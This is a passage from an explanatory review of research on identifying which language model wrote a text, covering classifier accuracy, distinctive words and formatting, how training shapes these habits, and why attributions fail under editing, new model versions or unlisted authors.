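Two other studies of newer models also report high accuracy, though on different tasks. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) fine-tuned a T5 model to identify which model wrote a political analysis. The classes were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large and "unknown", which covered Qwen and Llama. F1 on held-out texts was between 94.5% and 100% for every class. However, political analysis is a narrow genre, which may make each model's writing habits easier to learn.

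*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) examines how to verify that a company reselling access to a model really provides the one its customers pay for. Tian trained an LLM2vec classifier on 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and set the cut-off so that it would wrongly reject about 5% of genuine replies (in practice, 6% to 10%). When replies claimed to come from Sonnet, the classifier rejected 97% of those by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 87% of those by Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from Sonnet's own developer. It also rejected 97% of replies by MiniMax M3, which was absent from its training data. This is possible because the classifier only has to rule out the claimed model. These rates apply to conversations that the substitute model conducted from the start, and are lower when it takes over from the claimed model partway through.

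*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure of 81.4% for eight models from different families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. This isn't good evidence that models have become more alike. Random guessing among eight models would be right only 12.5% of the time, and because the study had 799 prompts, its classifier trained on about 640 answers per model instead of 10,000. The classifier was also a logistic regression, and Sun and colleagues got a similar 85.5% from one with five candidates and far more text.

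The classifier's accuracy depended heavily on the task. When Modarres and colleagues tested it on prompts from a source it hadn't trained on, average accuracy was 75.5%. In one of these tests, it was 95.3% for arguments and advice, but 35.9% for rewriting a given text and 39.4% for combining given sources. Each task had only 40 prompts, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. A model that rewrites someone else's text has less freedom in what to say and how to arrange it, so its own habits show less. Attribution may therefore be least accurate for editing, which many people use assistants for.

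Closely related models are still hard to tell apart. For pairs of Llama models, accuracy was between 61% and 72%, where guessing gives 50%. But shared ancestry doesn't always make models write alike. Modarres and colleagues also compared models with their distilled versions, smaller models trained to imitate them. Accuracy was 99.6% for Mistral-NeMo and its distilled version, but 75% and 78% for similar pairs from the Llama and Gemma families.

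### Attributing single brand recommendations

Simple methods can still do very well on a narrow set of questions. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (Żatuchin, 2026) used 5,028 answers about gifts, companies' reputations and leading brands in various industries. The answers came from GPT-5.2, Grok, Perplexity's sonar-pro, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without web search. A logistic regression on runs of two to four characters identified the system behind a single answer 97.84% of the time, compared with 31.5% for always naming the most common system.

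He tried to rule out easy explanations. The collection software had cut off most of Gemini's answers about leading brands mid-sentence, which would have made them easy to identify, so the classifier saw only the first 800 characters of every answer. No prompt appeared in both training and testing. Hiding the brand names made almost no difference. Statistics about formatting and similar surface features alone were enough to reach 95.79%.

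Even so, the headline figure probably overstates how well the method recognises a model. Not every system answered every kind of question. Perplexity, for example, never answered the gift questions, so the subject alone ruled it out for those texts. Questions about leading brands supplied 72% of the answers, and a classifier trained only on those answers made no mistakes. On gifts, accuracy was 92.4%, and it fell to between 60% and 77% when Żatuchin held out a whole group of Valentine's Day questions, such as those about presents for a husband.

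A change in how he collected the answers had a larger effect. One set came from systems with web search switched on, and many of its prompts asked for sources. Trained on all the other answers, the classifier correctly attributed all 120 Perplexity answers in that set but none of the 120 from Grok, so what it had learned about Grok didn't carry over. The Grok version may also have changed, but the records for the earlier answers don't include it.

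Żatuchin, who founded a company that measures how often AI systems mention brands, also tested the kind of summary such companies produce. He combined many answers into profiles of each system, with features such as the number of brands per answer. A classifier using these profiles identified the right system out of four only 66.5% of the time. When he trained it on answers about gifts and tested it on answers about leading brands, or the reverse, it matched profiles of Gemini and GPT-5.2 to the right system in just 4 of 32 cases. Gemini named far more brands than GPT-5.2 in answers about gifts (8.4 against 0.9 on average), but fewer in answers about leading brands (3.0 against 3.9). Classifying single answers from the same two systems still gave 89.9% balanced accuracy across the two subjects.

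## The words, formatting and content that set models apart

To find out which cues a classifier relies on, Sun and colleagues removed different kinds of information from the models' answers, trained a new classifier on each altered version, and measured how often it still identified the right model. Word choice alone was enough to identify the model for most texts. Formatting and content also carry cues, but much of the evidence overlaps.

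### Removing cues one at a time

The table shows the results for the five chat systems of 2024, the four small post-trained models and the base versions of those four.

| What the classifier received | Chat systems | Small post-trained models | Base versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words only, in order | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Words only, shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
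| Letters only, shuffled | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Deleting punctuation, formatting marks and extra spaces, so that only the words in their original order remained, lowered accuracy on the chat systems by two percentage points. A classifier therefore doesn't need those characters, but they still carry information, since formatting marks alone gave 73.1% accuracy. An answer that opens with "Certainly" and continues with bold headings contains two cues for ChatGPT, and a classifier that loses one can use the other. Because cues can overlap in this way, the percentages in the table don't measure each cue's share of the evidence.

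Base models use little formatting, but they still lost 12 points in the same test. Ordinary punctuation and spacing probably matter more for telling these models apart.

Shuffling the words in a reply destroys its phrases, sentence structure and opening, but accuracy on the chat systems was still 88.9%. This doesn't prove that the models differ mainly in style, because the words in a reply also reflect its content. If one answer about polar bears discusses shipping and another discusses diet, their words differ mostly because of what they discuss.

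Shuffling the letters leaves little more than letter counts and the length of the text. The classifier's accuracy is then 39.1%, almost twice the 20% expected from guessing among five candidates, though Sun and colleagues describe it as approaching chance. The models' letter frequencies are nearly identical, so length may explain much of the remaining accuracy. But the text model inside the classifier learned from ordinary words and may handle scrambled letters badly. If so, the test would understate how much letter counts help identify the model.

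To isolate formatting, the researchers kept only the marks for bold and italic text, headers, numbered lists, bullet points and code blocks, and replaced everything else with "xxx". The resulting text shows an answer's layout, but also how many points it makes, which depends partly on content.

They also tested the small post-trained models with prompts that restricted format or length. Accuracy was 91.4% when the models were told to write plain text without lists or bold type, and 93.0% when they were told to write a single paragraph of at most 100 words. These figures are not comparable with those for deleted formatting, because a model given such an instruction writes a different answer. But they show that an ordinary request about layout or length leaves most of the evidence intact.

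### From word counts to characteristic phrases

None of these tests names a particular word. For that, Sun and colleagues read the weights of the logistic regression described earlier. Its input is a score for each word and word pair called TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In its basic form, the score of a term $t$ in a text $d$ is

$$\text{tf-idf}(t,d) = n_{t,d}\,\ln\frac{N}{N_t}$$

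where $n_{t,d}$ is the number of times the term appears in the text, $N$ is the number of texts and $N_t$ is the number of texts that contain the term. Suppose there are 50,000 training texts. A word that appears twice in one text, and in only 1,000 texts overall, scores 2 × ln 50, or about 7.8. If "the" appears ten times in the same text but also in 49,500 of the 50,000, it scores only about 0.1.

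Each term has a separate weight for each candidate model, and the terms with the largest weights for a model are its characteristic phrases. ChatGPT's included "such as", "certainly" and "overall", and Claude's included "here", "according to" and "based on". Many of these phrases are transitions, which can appear in text on almost any subject.

Whether a phrase is characteristic of a model depends on which other models it is compared with. "Such as" distinguished ChatGPT from the other chat systems and Llama from the other small models. Gemma's phrases included "let me" and "know if", which suggests that it often ended by inviting the user to reply. The base models' lists were mostly common words like "the", "to" and "you".

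The differences are especially clear in opening words. ChatGPT often began with "Certainly" or "Below is", while Claude often referred to the material in the prompt, with phrases such as "According to the text". This helps explain how a classifier could identify the model about half the time after seeing one token. Base models, by contrast, share many of their most frequent first words, including "the", "and" and "of".

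Lists of phrases can overemphasize rare or striking terms. Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" clearly less often than the other chat systems, and small differences in such common words add up. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of one model's words and 4% of another's. A 200-word text that contains it ten times is then about 1.27 times as probable under the first model. That is very weak evidence, but ten independent cues of the same strength, each of which a reader would hardly notice, would together give a likelihood ratio of about 11.

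The models' formatting differed too. ChatGPT tended to add headers and put the key point of each numbered item in bold, while many of Claude's answers had neither headers nor bold text. Gemini used more italics than the other chat systems, and Gemma 2, Google's smaller model, used more than the other models in its group. The italics may therefore reflect Google's training methods as much as any one model.

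### Cues that remain after rewriting

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers, so one model worded every text. Classifiers identified the original chat system 91.4% of the time from paraphrases, 91.8% from Chinese translations and 58.1% from one-paragraph summaries. Each classifier was trained and tested on the same kind of rewrite, so the results show that cues remain after rewriting, but not that a classifier trained on ordinary answers would work on paraphrases.

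The summaries are the best of the three tests of content, because they remove most of the original wording, layout and detail. Accuracy was still 58.1%, almost three times chance. The models evidently differ in which points they make, or at least in which points are prominent enough to appear in a summary.

Paraphrases and translations isolate content less well, because a rewritten answer can keep its original headings, number of points and length. Modarres and colleagues provide evidence of this from eight newer models, among which guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. They compared four kinds of features: layout and punctuation, grammar and vocabulary statistics, words and short runs of characters, and an embedding, which is a vector another language model computes to represent a text's meaning. To strip a text, they cut words from its beginning and end, removed its formatting and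 punctuation, and converted it to lower case.

| Version of the text | Layout | Grammar | Words | Embedding | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 60.7% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Stripped | 25.6% | 49.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% |
| Paraphrased | 48.1% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 71.9% |
| Paraphrased, then stripped | 23.1% | 41.8% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% |

Paraphrasing alone hardly reduced the accuracy of the layout features, which suggests that it left much of the layout intact. Stripping the original texts removes little of their meaning, yet it also lowered the embedding's accuracy by 15 points, so even a method intended to capture meaning picks up surface features. After both paraphrasing and stripping, the four kinds of features together still identified the right model 55.9% of the time.

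The evidence doesn't show that meaning identifies a model better than exact word choice does, although Sun and colleagues conclude this from their rewriting tests. Shuffled words alone gave 88.9% accuracy, and neither shuffling nor rewriting cleanly separates wording from content.

Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers on English answers from eight models and tested them on the same models' Chinese answers. Grammar and vocabulary statistics were of little use, with an accuracy of 16.8%, compared with 40.2% for the embedding and 35.0% for layout features. This suggests that a model's habits of content and organisation partly carry over between languages, though most of the accuracy achieved within one language is lost.

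Sun and colleagues showed ChatGPT 35 pairs of anonymous answers, each from two models given the same prompt, and asked it to list the differences. It described ChatGPT's answers as detailed, with plenty of background, and Claude's as direct and limited to essential points. Claude, Grok and Gemini gave similar descriptions when they were the judges. The sample is small and the researchers told the judges which aspects to examine, so the descriptions are better as illustrations than as measurements.

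Two answers to the same prompt tend to be closer in meaning when the same model wrote both. Sun and colleagues measured this with BERTScore, a score for similarity of meaning, which averaged 0.48 for two answers from one chat system and 0.22 for answers from two different systems.

### Grammatical style

Models also differ in how they build sentences. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) measured this with 66 features, such as the rates of passive verbs and hedging phrases, that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to compare kinds of writing. They used human texts from six genres, including news, fiction and academic writing. They gave each model roughly the first 500 words of each text and asked it to write 500 more in the same style, then compared the model's continuation with the human author's next 500 words.

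All four post-trained models in the study tended to write dense sentences with many nouns. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "leaning on his agility, he dances around the ring", 5.3 times as often as the human authors. It used nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often. The base versions of Llama 3 were much closer to human rates.

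A classifier that used only these features had to attribute each text to a human, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini or one of four versions of Llama 3. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Most of its errors confused two sizes of the same model, and it mistook only 4.2% of machine texts for human ones. Grammar is therefore a much better cue to a model's family than to its exact version. The models had received a short sample of the style they were supposed to match, but this wasn't enough to hide their grammatical habits.

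*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It asked six models to imitate individual human reviewers, and each model's reviews still formed a separate cluster on a two-dimensional map. These clusters are weaker evidence than a classifier's accuracy, because such maps can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

Genre affects all such measurements, because people write differently in different settings. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) allows for this by comparing how much a model differs from a human author with how much two consecutive passages of human text usually differ. Without such a baseline, a researcher could mistake ordinary variation for a trait of the model.

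### Shared habits and distinctive ones

Habits that most assistants share help to detect machine-written text but do little to identify which model wrote it. Using nouns in place of pronouns seems to be one such habit. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with language models had 50% fewer pronouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. Even when the researchers asked the models for minimal edits, pronouns fell by 31% to 56%, while people who revised essays typically changed the rate of any part of speech by less than 5%.

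A habit that several models share can still identify one of them if its strength varies. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human authors did, while the larger post-trained Llama used it 24 times as often. Either rate suggests a machine author, but GPT-4o's is almost seven times Llama's. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts. The GPT-4o models also used words such as "barely" and "nearly" more often than people did, while all the Llama models used them less often.

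Very large differences in word frequency between a model and human authors can come from very little text. One base version of Llama used the name "Deborah" 52 times as often as the human authors, largely because a single document repeated it 308 times. A researcher looking for a model's habits should also count how many documents contain a word.

The em dash is more useful for identifying which model wrote a text than for detecting whether a model wrote it, though many readers take it as a sign of machine writing. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked twelve models for essays on ten everyday topics and counted the em dashes per 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 used 10.6, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1 and DeepSeek V3 used 7.0, while two Llama models used none. Eight published human essays ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. A text full of em dashes could easily be human, but it is unlikely to be an unedited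 essay by either of those Llama models. Each model wrote only ten essays under each set of instructions, so the difference between GPT-4.1 and Claude is less certain than the absence of em dashes in the Llama essays.

Another familiar pattern in model-written text is to reject one description to offer a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey." *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) compares how often three Claude models and human authors use such contrasts. In speeches, the models used 33.5 per 10,000 words and the human authors 14.9. The models used fewer than people in informal answers to questions, 1.3 compared with 8.2. Neither difference is statistically significant after correcting for the seven genres tested.

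Errors in the software Boggia used to count contrasts may also affect the result for informal answers. When an Italian version of the software was tested, 82% of the contrasts it found in machine text were real, but only 17% of those in human text were. If the English version makes similar errors, the human rates are too high. The models' excess in speeches would then be larger than it seems, while their apparently lower rate in informal answers could partly or wholly disappear. Since all three models come from Anthropic, the study also can't show whether the habit distinguishes Claude from other assistants.

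*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research and public discussion up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. Many users complain about phrases a model repeats, but they often omit the exact version and never say how many answers lacked the phrase. The word lists from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to which model wrote a text today.

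### Where the habits come from

A model's habits depend heavily on the answers it trains on. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the same dialogues, which ChatGPT had written. After this training, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%.

In the other experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of the Qwen2.5-7B base model, one on answers from the post-trained version of Llama and the other on answers to the same prompts from the post-trained version of Gemma. A classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. Together, the experiments suggest that example answers can matter far more to a model's recognisable style than the base model does.

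Each copy most likely acquired its teacher's particular habits, because fine-tuning of this kind rewards a model for reproducing the examples. The 98.9% doesn't prove this by itself, since the copies could differ from each other in new ways. A more direct test would be to train a classifier on text from the original Llama and Gemma and check whether it assigned each copy's text to the right teacher.

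If several developers train on answers from the same assistant, their models should come to resemble it. To look for such resemblances, Sun and colleagues left one model out of the classifier's training and checked which of the other models the classifier picked for the omitted model's texts. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. When the candidates included Microsoft's Phi-4, which trained on a large amount of machine-written text, the classifier attributed 76.0% of DeepSeek's answers to Phi-4. Since the classifier always picks a candidate, these figures show only the closest match.

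Training on human preferences may also lead models to overuse certain words. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) lists this as one of several possible causes of ChatGPT's overuse of "delve", along with the original training data and later fine-tuning data. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) examined the idea by having the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The post-trained version used the verb "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the base version. Of the 814 words that the post-trained version used significantly more often than the base version, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real abstracts.

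This comparison shows that something in post-training made these words more common, but post-training includes more than preference data. Juzek and Ward therefore recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, where technology companies often hire raters, and showed them pairs of abstracts of similar length and content. One abstract in each pair had more of the words that post-training had made more common. They excluded careless participants, and 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favoured that abstract.

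The evidence for a real preference is weaker than the paper reports. Its main test treats every choice as independent, although each participant made up to 20 of them. A second analysis accounts for these repeated choices, but tests whether the preference differs from zero instead of from 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The preference is 2.4 points above an even split, or about 1.5 standard errors, so chance could plausibly explain it. In pairs where the fuller abstract contained "nuanced", the word whose frequency had risen most, participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time.

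A developer can use its own training records to trace a habit more directly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. A personality called "Nerdy", which users could select, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its rate per response was nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

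OpenAI traced the habit to reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, an automatic score for the "Nerdy" personality tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The score applied only when the model was using that personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks the habit spread further when developers reused the model's answers as examples for later training, and it found many creature words in the examples used to train GPT-5.5. This unusually well-documented case shows how a small accident of training can become a cue peculiar to one developer's models.

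Post-training can also remove a habit. Freeburg found 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words in text by the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and none in text by the post-trained version. He suggests that models learn to use dashes from markdown, a set of plain-text formatting marks common on programming sites, and that post-training then strengthens or suppresses the habit. As evidence, he notes that several models kept using em dashes after he told them to avoid headings, lists and bold text. But that instruction didn't mention dashes, so the result also fits most other explanations.

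An article in Scientific American raises the possibility that models prime themselves with words they have already used. That could make a favourite word recur within a text, but it can't explain why models differ in their first word.

Since training creates these habits, more training can change them. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems and varied how strongly the fine-tuning changed them. The stronger the change, the more easily a classifier could tell a model's ordinary answers from those of the original, although models with neighbouring strengths were often hard to tell apart. A developer can make such changes without renaming the model. Wu and colleagues report that Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and three days later replaced it, under the same name, with a version modified to repeat itself less.

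## When attribution from text fails or misleads

A classifier trained on five authors must assign every text to one of them, even when someone else wrote it. This forced choice was useful earlier for showing which models resemble each other, but in an investigation it causes errors that can look like clear results.

### When the true author is not on the list

Sun and colleagues tested a classifier on answers from a model left out of its training, so it could only attribute them to one of the five models it knew. Random guessing would have attributed about 20% of the answers to each of the five, but the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT and 55.9% of ChatGPT's to Phi-4. It also tended to attribute Claude's and Gemini's answers to ChatGPT.

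The classifier's probabilities may show little sign of this. It scores each candidate, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. If a text scores 4 for ChatGPT and 0 for each of the other four candidates, ChatGPT's probability is $e^4/(e^4+4)$, or about 93%. A text that scores −6 for ChatGPT and −10 for the others also gets 93%, although its score is lower for every candidate.

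A related error occurs when a model has learned from another model's outputs. Ko and colleagues tested six models that are publicly known to have trained on text from GPT, Claude or Gemini. Their method attributed 63.3% to 93.6% of the texts, depending on the model, to the model it had learned from. These attributions are useful to someone looking for copying, but they are wrong about which model wrote the text.

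### Methods that can answer "none of these"

The simplest remedy is for the software to name no author when the highest probability is below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more texts by unknown authors, but also more by known ones.

*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) measures this compromise for images. The researchers trained a classifier on 17 image generators, held out 10 others, and set the threshold to accept 95% of images from the known generators. The classifier's confidence separated known from unknown generators fairly well, with an AUROC of about 90%, but modified versions of known generators were the hardest to reject. When Midjourney 7 was among the known generators, the classifier assigned most Midjourney 6 images to one of the known generators with high confidence. Text classifiers may well have the same weakness, since closely related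 language models are also hard to tell apart.

Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *MultiGhostBench*, applied thresholds to text. They had five language models write 928 books, averaging about 59,000 words, in six languages, and held out one of these authors at a time. Unseen authors generally reduced performance more than unseen genres did. In Italian, Chinese and English, a classifier built on the multilingual text model XLM-RoBERTa handled unseen authors worse after training on 10 to 30 books per author than on 1 to 5. Greco and colleagues suggest that it became overconfident and named a known author when it should have rejected the text. A simpler method that counts n-grams benefited most from extra books and was best on unseen authors in five of the six languages.

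Another option is to train the classifier with an extra "unknown" class. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026), which is also about images, describes such methods as effective against overconfident mistakes but aimed less at difficult unseen generators. A researcher can fill the extra class only with output from models that are already available, so a new model's output may still resemble one of the named classes more than the "unknown" class.

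Ko and colleagues tried a third rule. Their method, ATLAS, adapts one language model separately to each family's writing and compares the probabilities that the adapted versions assign to a text. In one experiment, the families were GPT, Claude and Gemini, and ATLAS rejected a text as belonging to none of them if the original model assigned it a higher probability than all three adapted versions did. This rule rejected about 70% of the texts by two small models, Falcon3-7B and Granite-3.0-8B, but at most 0.4% of the texts by each of seven recent models from DeepSeek, GLM, MiniMax and Kimi, which are also outside the three families. ATLAS attributed 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts to GPT and 93.8% of MiniMax-M2.7's to Claude.

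Those developers may have trained on GPT's or Claude's outputs, though Ko and colleagues don't assume it. The rule may also be too weak, since almost any recent assistant's prose could be closer to GPT's or Claude's than to an unadapted model's predictions. Either way, including a "none" option doesn't guarantee that the software will return "none" when that is the correct answer.

### When the suspected model is rare

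Even with every author on the list, a verdict's reliability depends on how much of the text each model wrote. Suppose a classifier recognises 97.1% of the texts by each of five models, the average in Sun and colleagues' test, and an investigator applies it to a collection in which model A wrote 1% of the texts. The example needs three more assumptions:

- The other four models wrote all the remaining texts.
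- Errors spread evenly over the four wrong names, so each gets 0.725% of a model's texts.
- The texts are as easy to classify as those in the test.

Out of 10,000 texts, A wrote 100, and the classifier correctly attributes about 97 of them to A. It also attributes 0.725% of the other 9,900 texts to A, which is about 72. The share of attributions to A that are correct is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.971}{0.01 \times 0.971 + 0.99 \times 0.00725} \approx 57\%$$

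The table repeats the calculation for other shares. In the first row all five models wrote equally many texts, as in the laboratory test.

| Share of texts written by A | Attributions to A that are correct |
|---|---|
| 20% | 97% |
| 5% | 88% |
| 1% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 12% |

The verdict is equally strong evidence in every row. Its likelihood ratio is 97.1 divided by 0.725, or about 134, so it multiplies the odds that A is the author by 134. Odds of 1 to 99 become 134 to 99, only slightly better than even.

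In practice, a classifier confuses some pairs of models more often than others. Sun and colleagues' classifier was right 97.2% of the time when choosing between ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and 99.9% of the time when choosing between Gemini and DeepSeek. So if DeepSeek wrote most of the texts in a collection, an attribution to ChatGPT would deserve more doubt than an attribution to Gemini.

A model missing from the candidate list can cause many more false attributions. Suppose A is ChatGPT, and Grok, which isn't on the list, wrote a tenth of the collection. If the classifier attributes 82.8% of Grok's 1,000 texts to ChatGPT, as in the leave-one-out test, it adds 828 false attributions. Fewer than 10% of the attributions to ChatGPT would then be correct. This calculation combines figures from two different classifiers, so it is only an illustration.

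### Shortened, reformatted and reworded text

People often edit a model's answer before anyone else sees it. Modarres and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of how this affects attribution. They repeated their English tests with the prompts machine-translated into Persian and Chinese, and no prompt appeared in both training and testing. The table gives their classifier's accuracy when it used all its kinds of features. The last column gives its accuracy when it was trained on one language and tested on another, without features that record exact words. Guessing among the eight models would be right 12.5% of the time.

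| Version of the text | English | Persian | Chinese | Across languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% | 86.4% | 83.6% | 33.4% |
| Opening and closing words cut | 76.1% | 83.0% | 79.9% | 31.9% |
| Formatting also removed | 71.9% | 79.2% | 76.4% | 25.0% |
| Punctuation and capitals also removed | 67.0% | 77.1% | 72.5% | 24.1% |
| A third of sentences paraphrased | 77.9% | 83.2% | 81.1% | 33.6% |
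| Whole text paraphrased | 71.9% | 79.3% | 79.5% | 33.9% |
| A third paraphrased, then all cuts and removals | 61.5% | 72.5% | 69.2% | 23.4% |
| Whole text paraphrased, then all cuts and removals | 55.9% | 66.5% | 67.3% | 23.1% |

A classifier can still recognise which model wrote a text after any single change, but its accuracy falls further as changes are combined. Cutting 15 words from each end of an English answer, the amount removed from any answer longer than 50 words, lowers accuracy by about five percentage points. Rewording a third of the sentences lowers it by less than four. After full paraphrasing and all the removals, the classifier misattributes about 44% of English texts, compared with 19% of unaltered ones.

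These figures probably understate the problem for an investigator, because Modarres and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, apparently retrained the classifier for each version of the text. Also, GPT-4o mini wrote all the paraphrases and was told to keep every fact and roughly the original length. A person who edits an answer may drop half of it or add new material.

Length matters much more once a text has lost its obvious cues. For answers of at least 400 words with every change in the last row applied, the classifier was right about half the time when given the full text. It was right about 22% of the time when given only 50 words from the beginning or middle, and about 27% when given the last 50. A short quotation from an edited answer is therefore very weak evidence of which model wrote it.

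### Attribution across languages

Accuracy was slightly higher within Persian and within Chinese than within English. Greco and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had few books for training, with the best results in Chinese and weaker results in English. They suggest that the quality of the models' Chinese is more uneven, so each model has more recognisable faults. That could also explain the Persian result, but neither study tests this explanation.

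The loss of accuracy between English and Chinese, described earlier, also occurs between other languages. When Modarres and colleagues used all the transferable features together, accuracy ranged from 19.7% (trained on Persian, tested on English) to 39.0% (trained on English, tested on Chinese). Paraphrasing did not change the average, presumably because a change of language has already replaced the exact wording. Removing formatting lowered the average by about seven points, so much of what carries over between languages seems to be layout.

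One method represents each answer as a vector of its meaning and subtracts the average vector of all eight models' answers to the same prompt. This raised accuracy across languages from 30.6% to 53.0%. Few investigators could use the method, because someone who has only the text usually doesn't know the prompt and so can't collect the other models' answers to it.

Long texts and a multilingual text model can make transfer between languages much easier. Greco and colleagues' XLM-RoBERTa classifier, trained on Italian books, reached an F1 of 98% on Spanish ones and averaged 89% over the other five languages. Training on Russian books gave an average of only 41%. Methods based on n-grams or token-probability statistics scored close to zero for most language pairs.

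### New versions, settings and styles

Developers replace their models every few months, and a classifier trained on old versions performs poorly on text from the new ones. Ko and colleagues trained classifiers on one version from each of five families, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and tested them on three later versions, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. All the texts were plain prose of about 90 to 220 words. The table compares Sun and colleagues' method with ATLAS.

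| Test texts | Sun and colleagues' method | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects and versions | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New kinds of text, with a persona | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| New versions | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| Both changes | 65.3% | 74.3% |

On text from new model versions, the older method's share of wrong verdicts rose from 0.4% to 28%. ATLAS did better partly because it limits how much any one token can count. In a smaller experiment, this limit alone raised its accuracy on new versions from 78.2% to 82.8%. One plausible reason is that a new version may stop using a few words the old one used often, and without the limit those words can outweigh the rest of the text.

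Retraining on the new version should recover most of the loss, but only if the investigator knows the model has changed. The name alone may not reveal a change, as when Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro but kept the same name.

For the texts in the second row of the table, the prompt told each model to write as a patent specialist or as a member of an online forum. The kind of text also changed, and together the two changes lowered the older method's score by less than five points. In Sun and colleagues' tests, plain text and short answers also lowered scores only slightly, and models asked to match a human author's style kept many of their own habits. So an ordinary request for a different style doesn't seem to hide the model well, although it adds to the effect of a new model version.

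Temperature matters more than the earlier experiments suggested. Ko and colleagues also used OpenTuringBench, a collection of news articles by seven small open models. When the test articles came from the same models at higher temperatures, the accuracy of Sun and colleagues' method fell from 89.9% to 70.2%, and that of ATLAS from 99.8% to 89.7%. This is compatible with the finding that a classifier can hardly tell one temperature from another. A higher temperature makes a model choose improbable words more often, which may make its usual patterns harder to detect without adding a recognisable pattern of its own.

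A change of genre can also reduce accuracy more than the table shows. When OpenTuringBench tested classifiers trained only on news on essays, the older method was right only 41.1% of the time, compared with 95.7% for ATLAS. The classifiers in the table were trained on four kinds of text, which probably made them less dependent on any one.

### Text by a person and a model together

Attribution is weakest when a model revises or continues something a person wrote. On such texts in OpenTuringBench, ATLAS, the best of ten methods, identified the right model 41.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for Sun and colleagues' method and about 14% for guessing among the seven models. Many of the words may be the person's, and a classifier that assigns the whole text to one author cannot exclude them. Ko and colleagues propose that future methods instead identify which author wrote each part.

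The average for such tasks can also hide large differences between models. When Modarres and colleagues asked for a rewrite of a supplied passage, their classifier recognised 75% of Claude Haiku 4.5's versions but only 12.5% (5 of 40) of GPT-4.1's. When the task was to combine supplied sources, it recognised all 40 of Claude's texts but only 6 of GPT-4.1's. The figures for Claude count only how many of its own texts the classifier recognised. The classifier may also have attributed many other models' texts to Claude, so a verdict of Claude isn't necessarily reliable on these tasks.

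### Using a verdict as proof

*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) notes that forensic linguists increasingly face the question of whether a particular model produced a text. It predicts that they will benefit from classifiers such as one that distinguishes GPT-4.1's code from GPT-4o's with more than 97% accuracy. The chance that a given verdict is right also depends on who else could have written the text, how often each candidate writes such texts, and what happened to the text afterwards, so it can differ from the classifier's overall accuracy.

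People can also deceive a classifier deliberately. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* that rewriting a text can shift the classifier's attribution towards a chosen model.

A classifier's attribution is more useful when other evidence has narrowed the list of candidate models. If a company's records show that its staff had access to only three models, a classifier trained on their recent output on similar tasks can help decide which one wrote a text. The same attribution is much weaker evidence when the text is an anonymous post, because almost any model could have written it and a person may have edited it.

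Testing several texts from one source can make an attribution more reliable, but only by reducing errors that vary from text to text. In the example with model A, two independent verdicts for A would raise the probability from 57% to more than 99%. If the true author is an unlisted model that resembles A, the errors aren't independent, and more text makes the wrong attribution look more convincing.

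Modarres and colleagues warn against using their method as the only basis for decisions about individuals. When someone is accused of cheating or copying, the method's verdict can justify checking drafts, account records or the provider's logs. These can show which model the person used without relying on how the text reads.

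## Reading authorship from a model's internal activations

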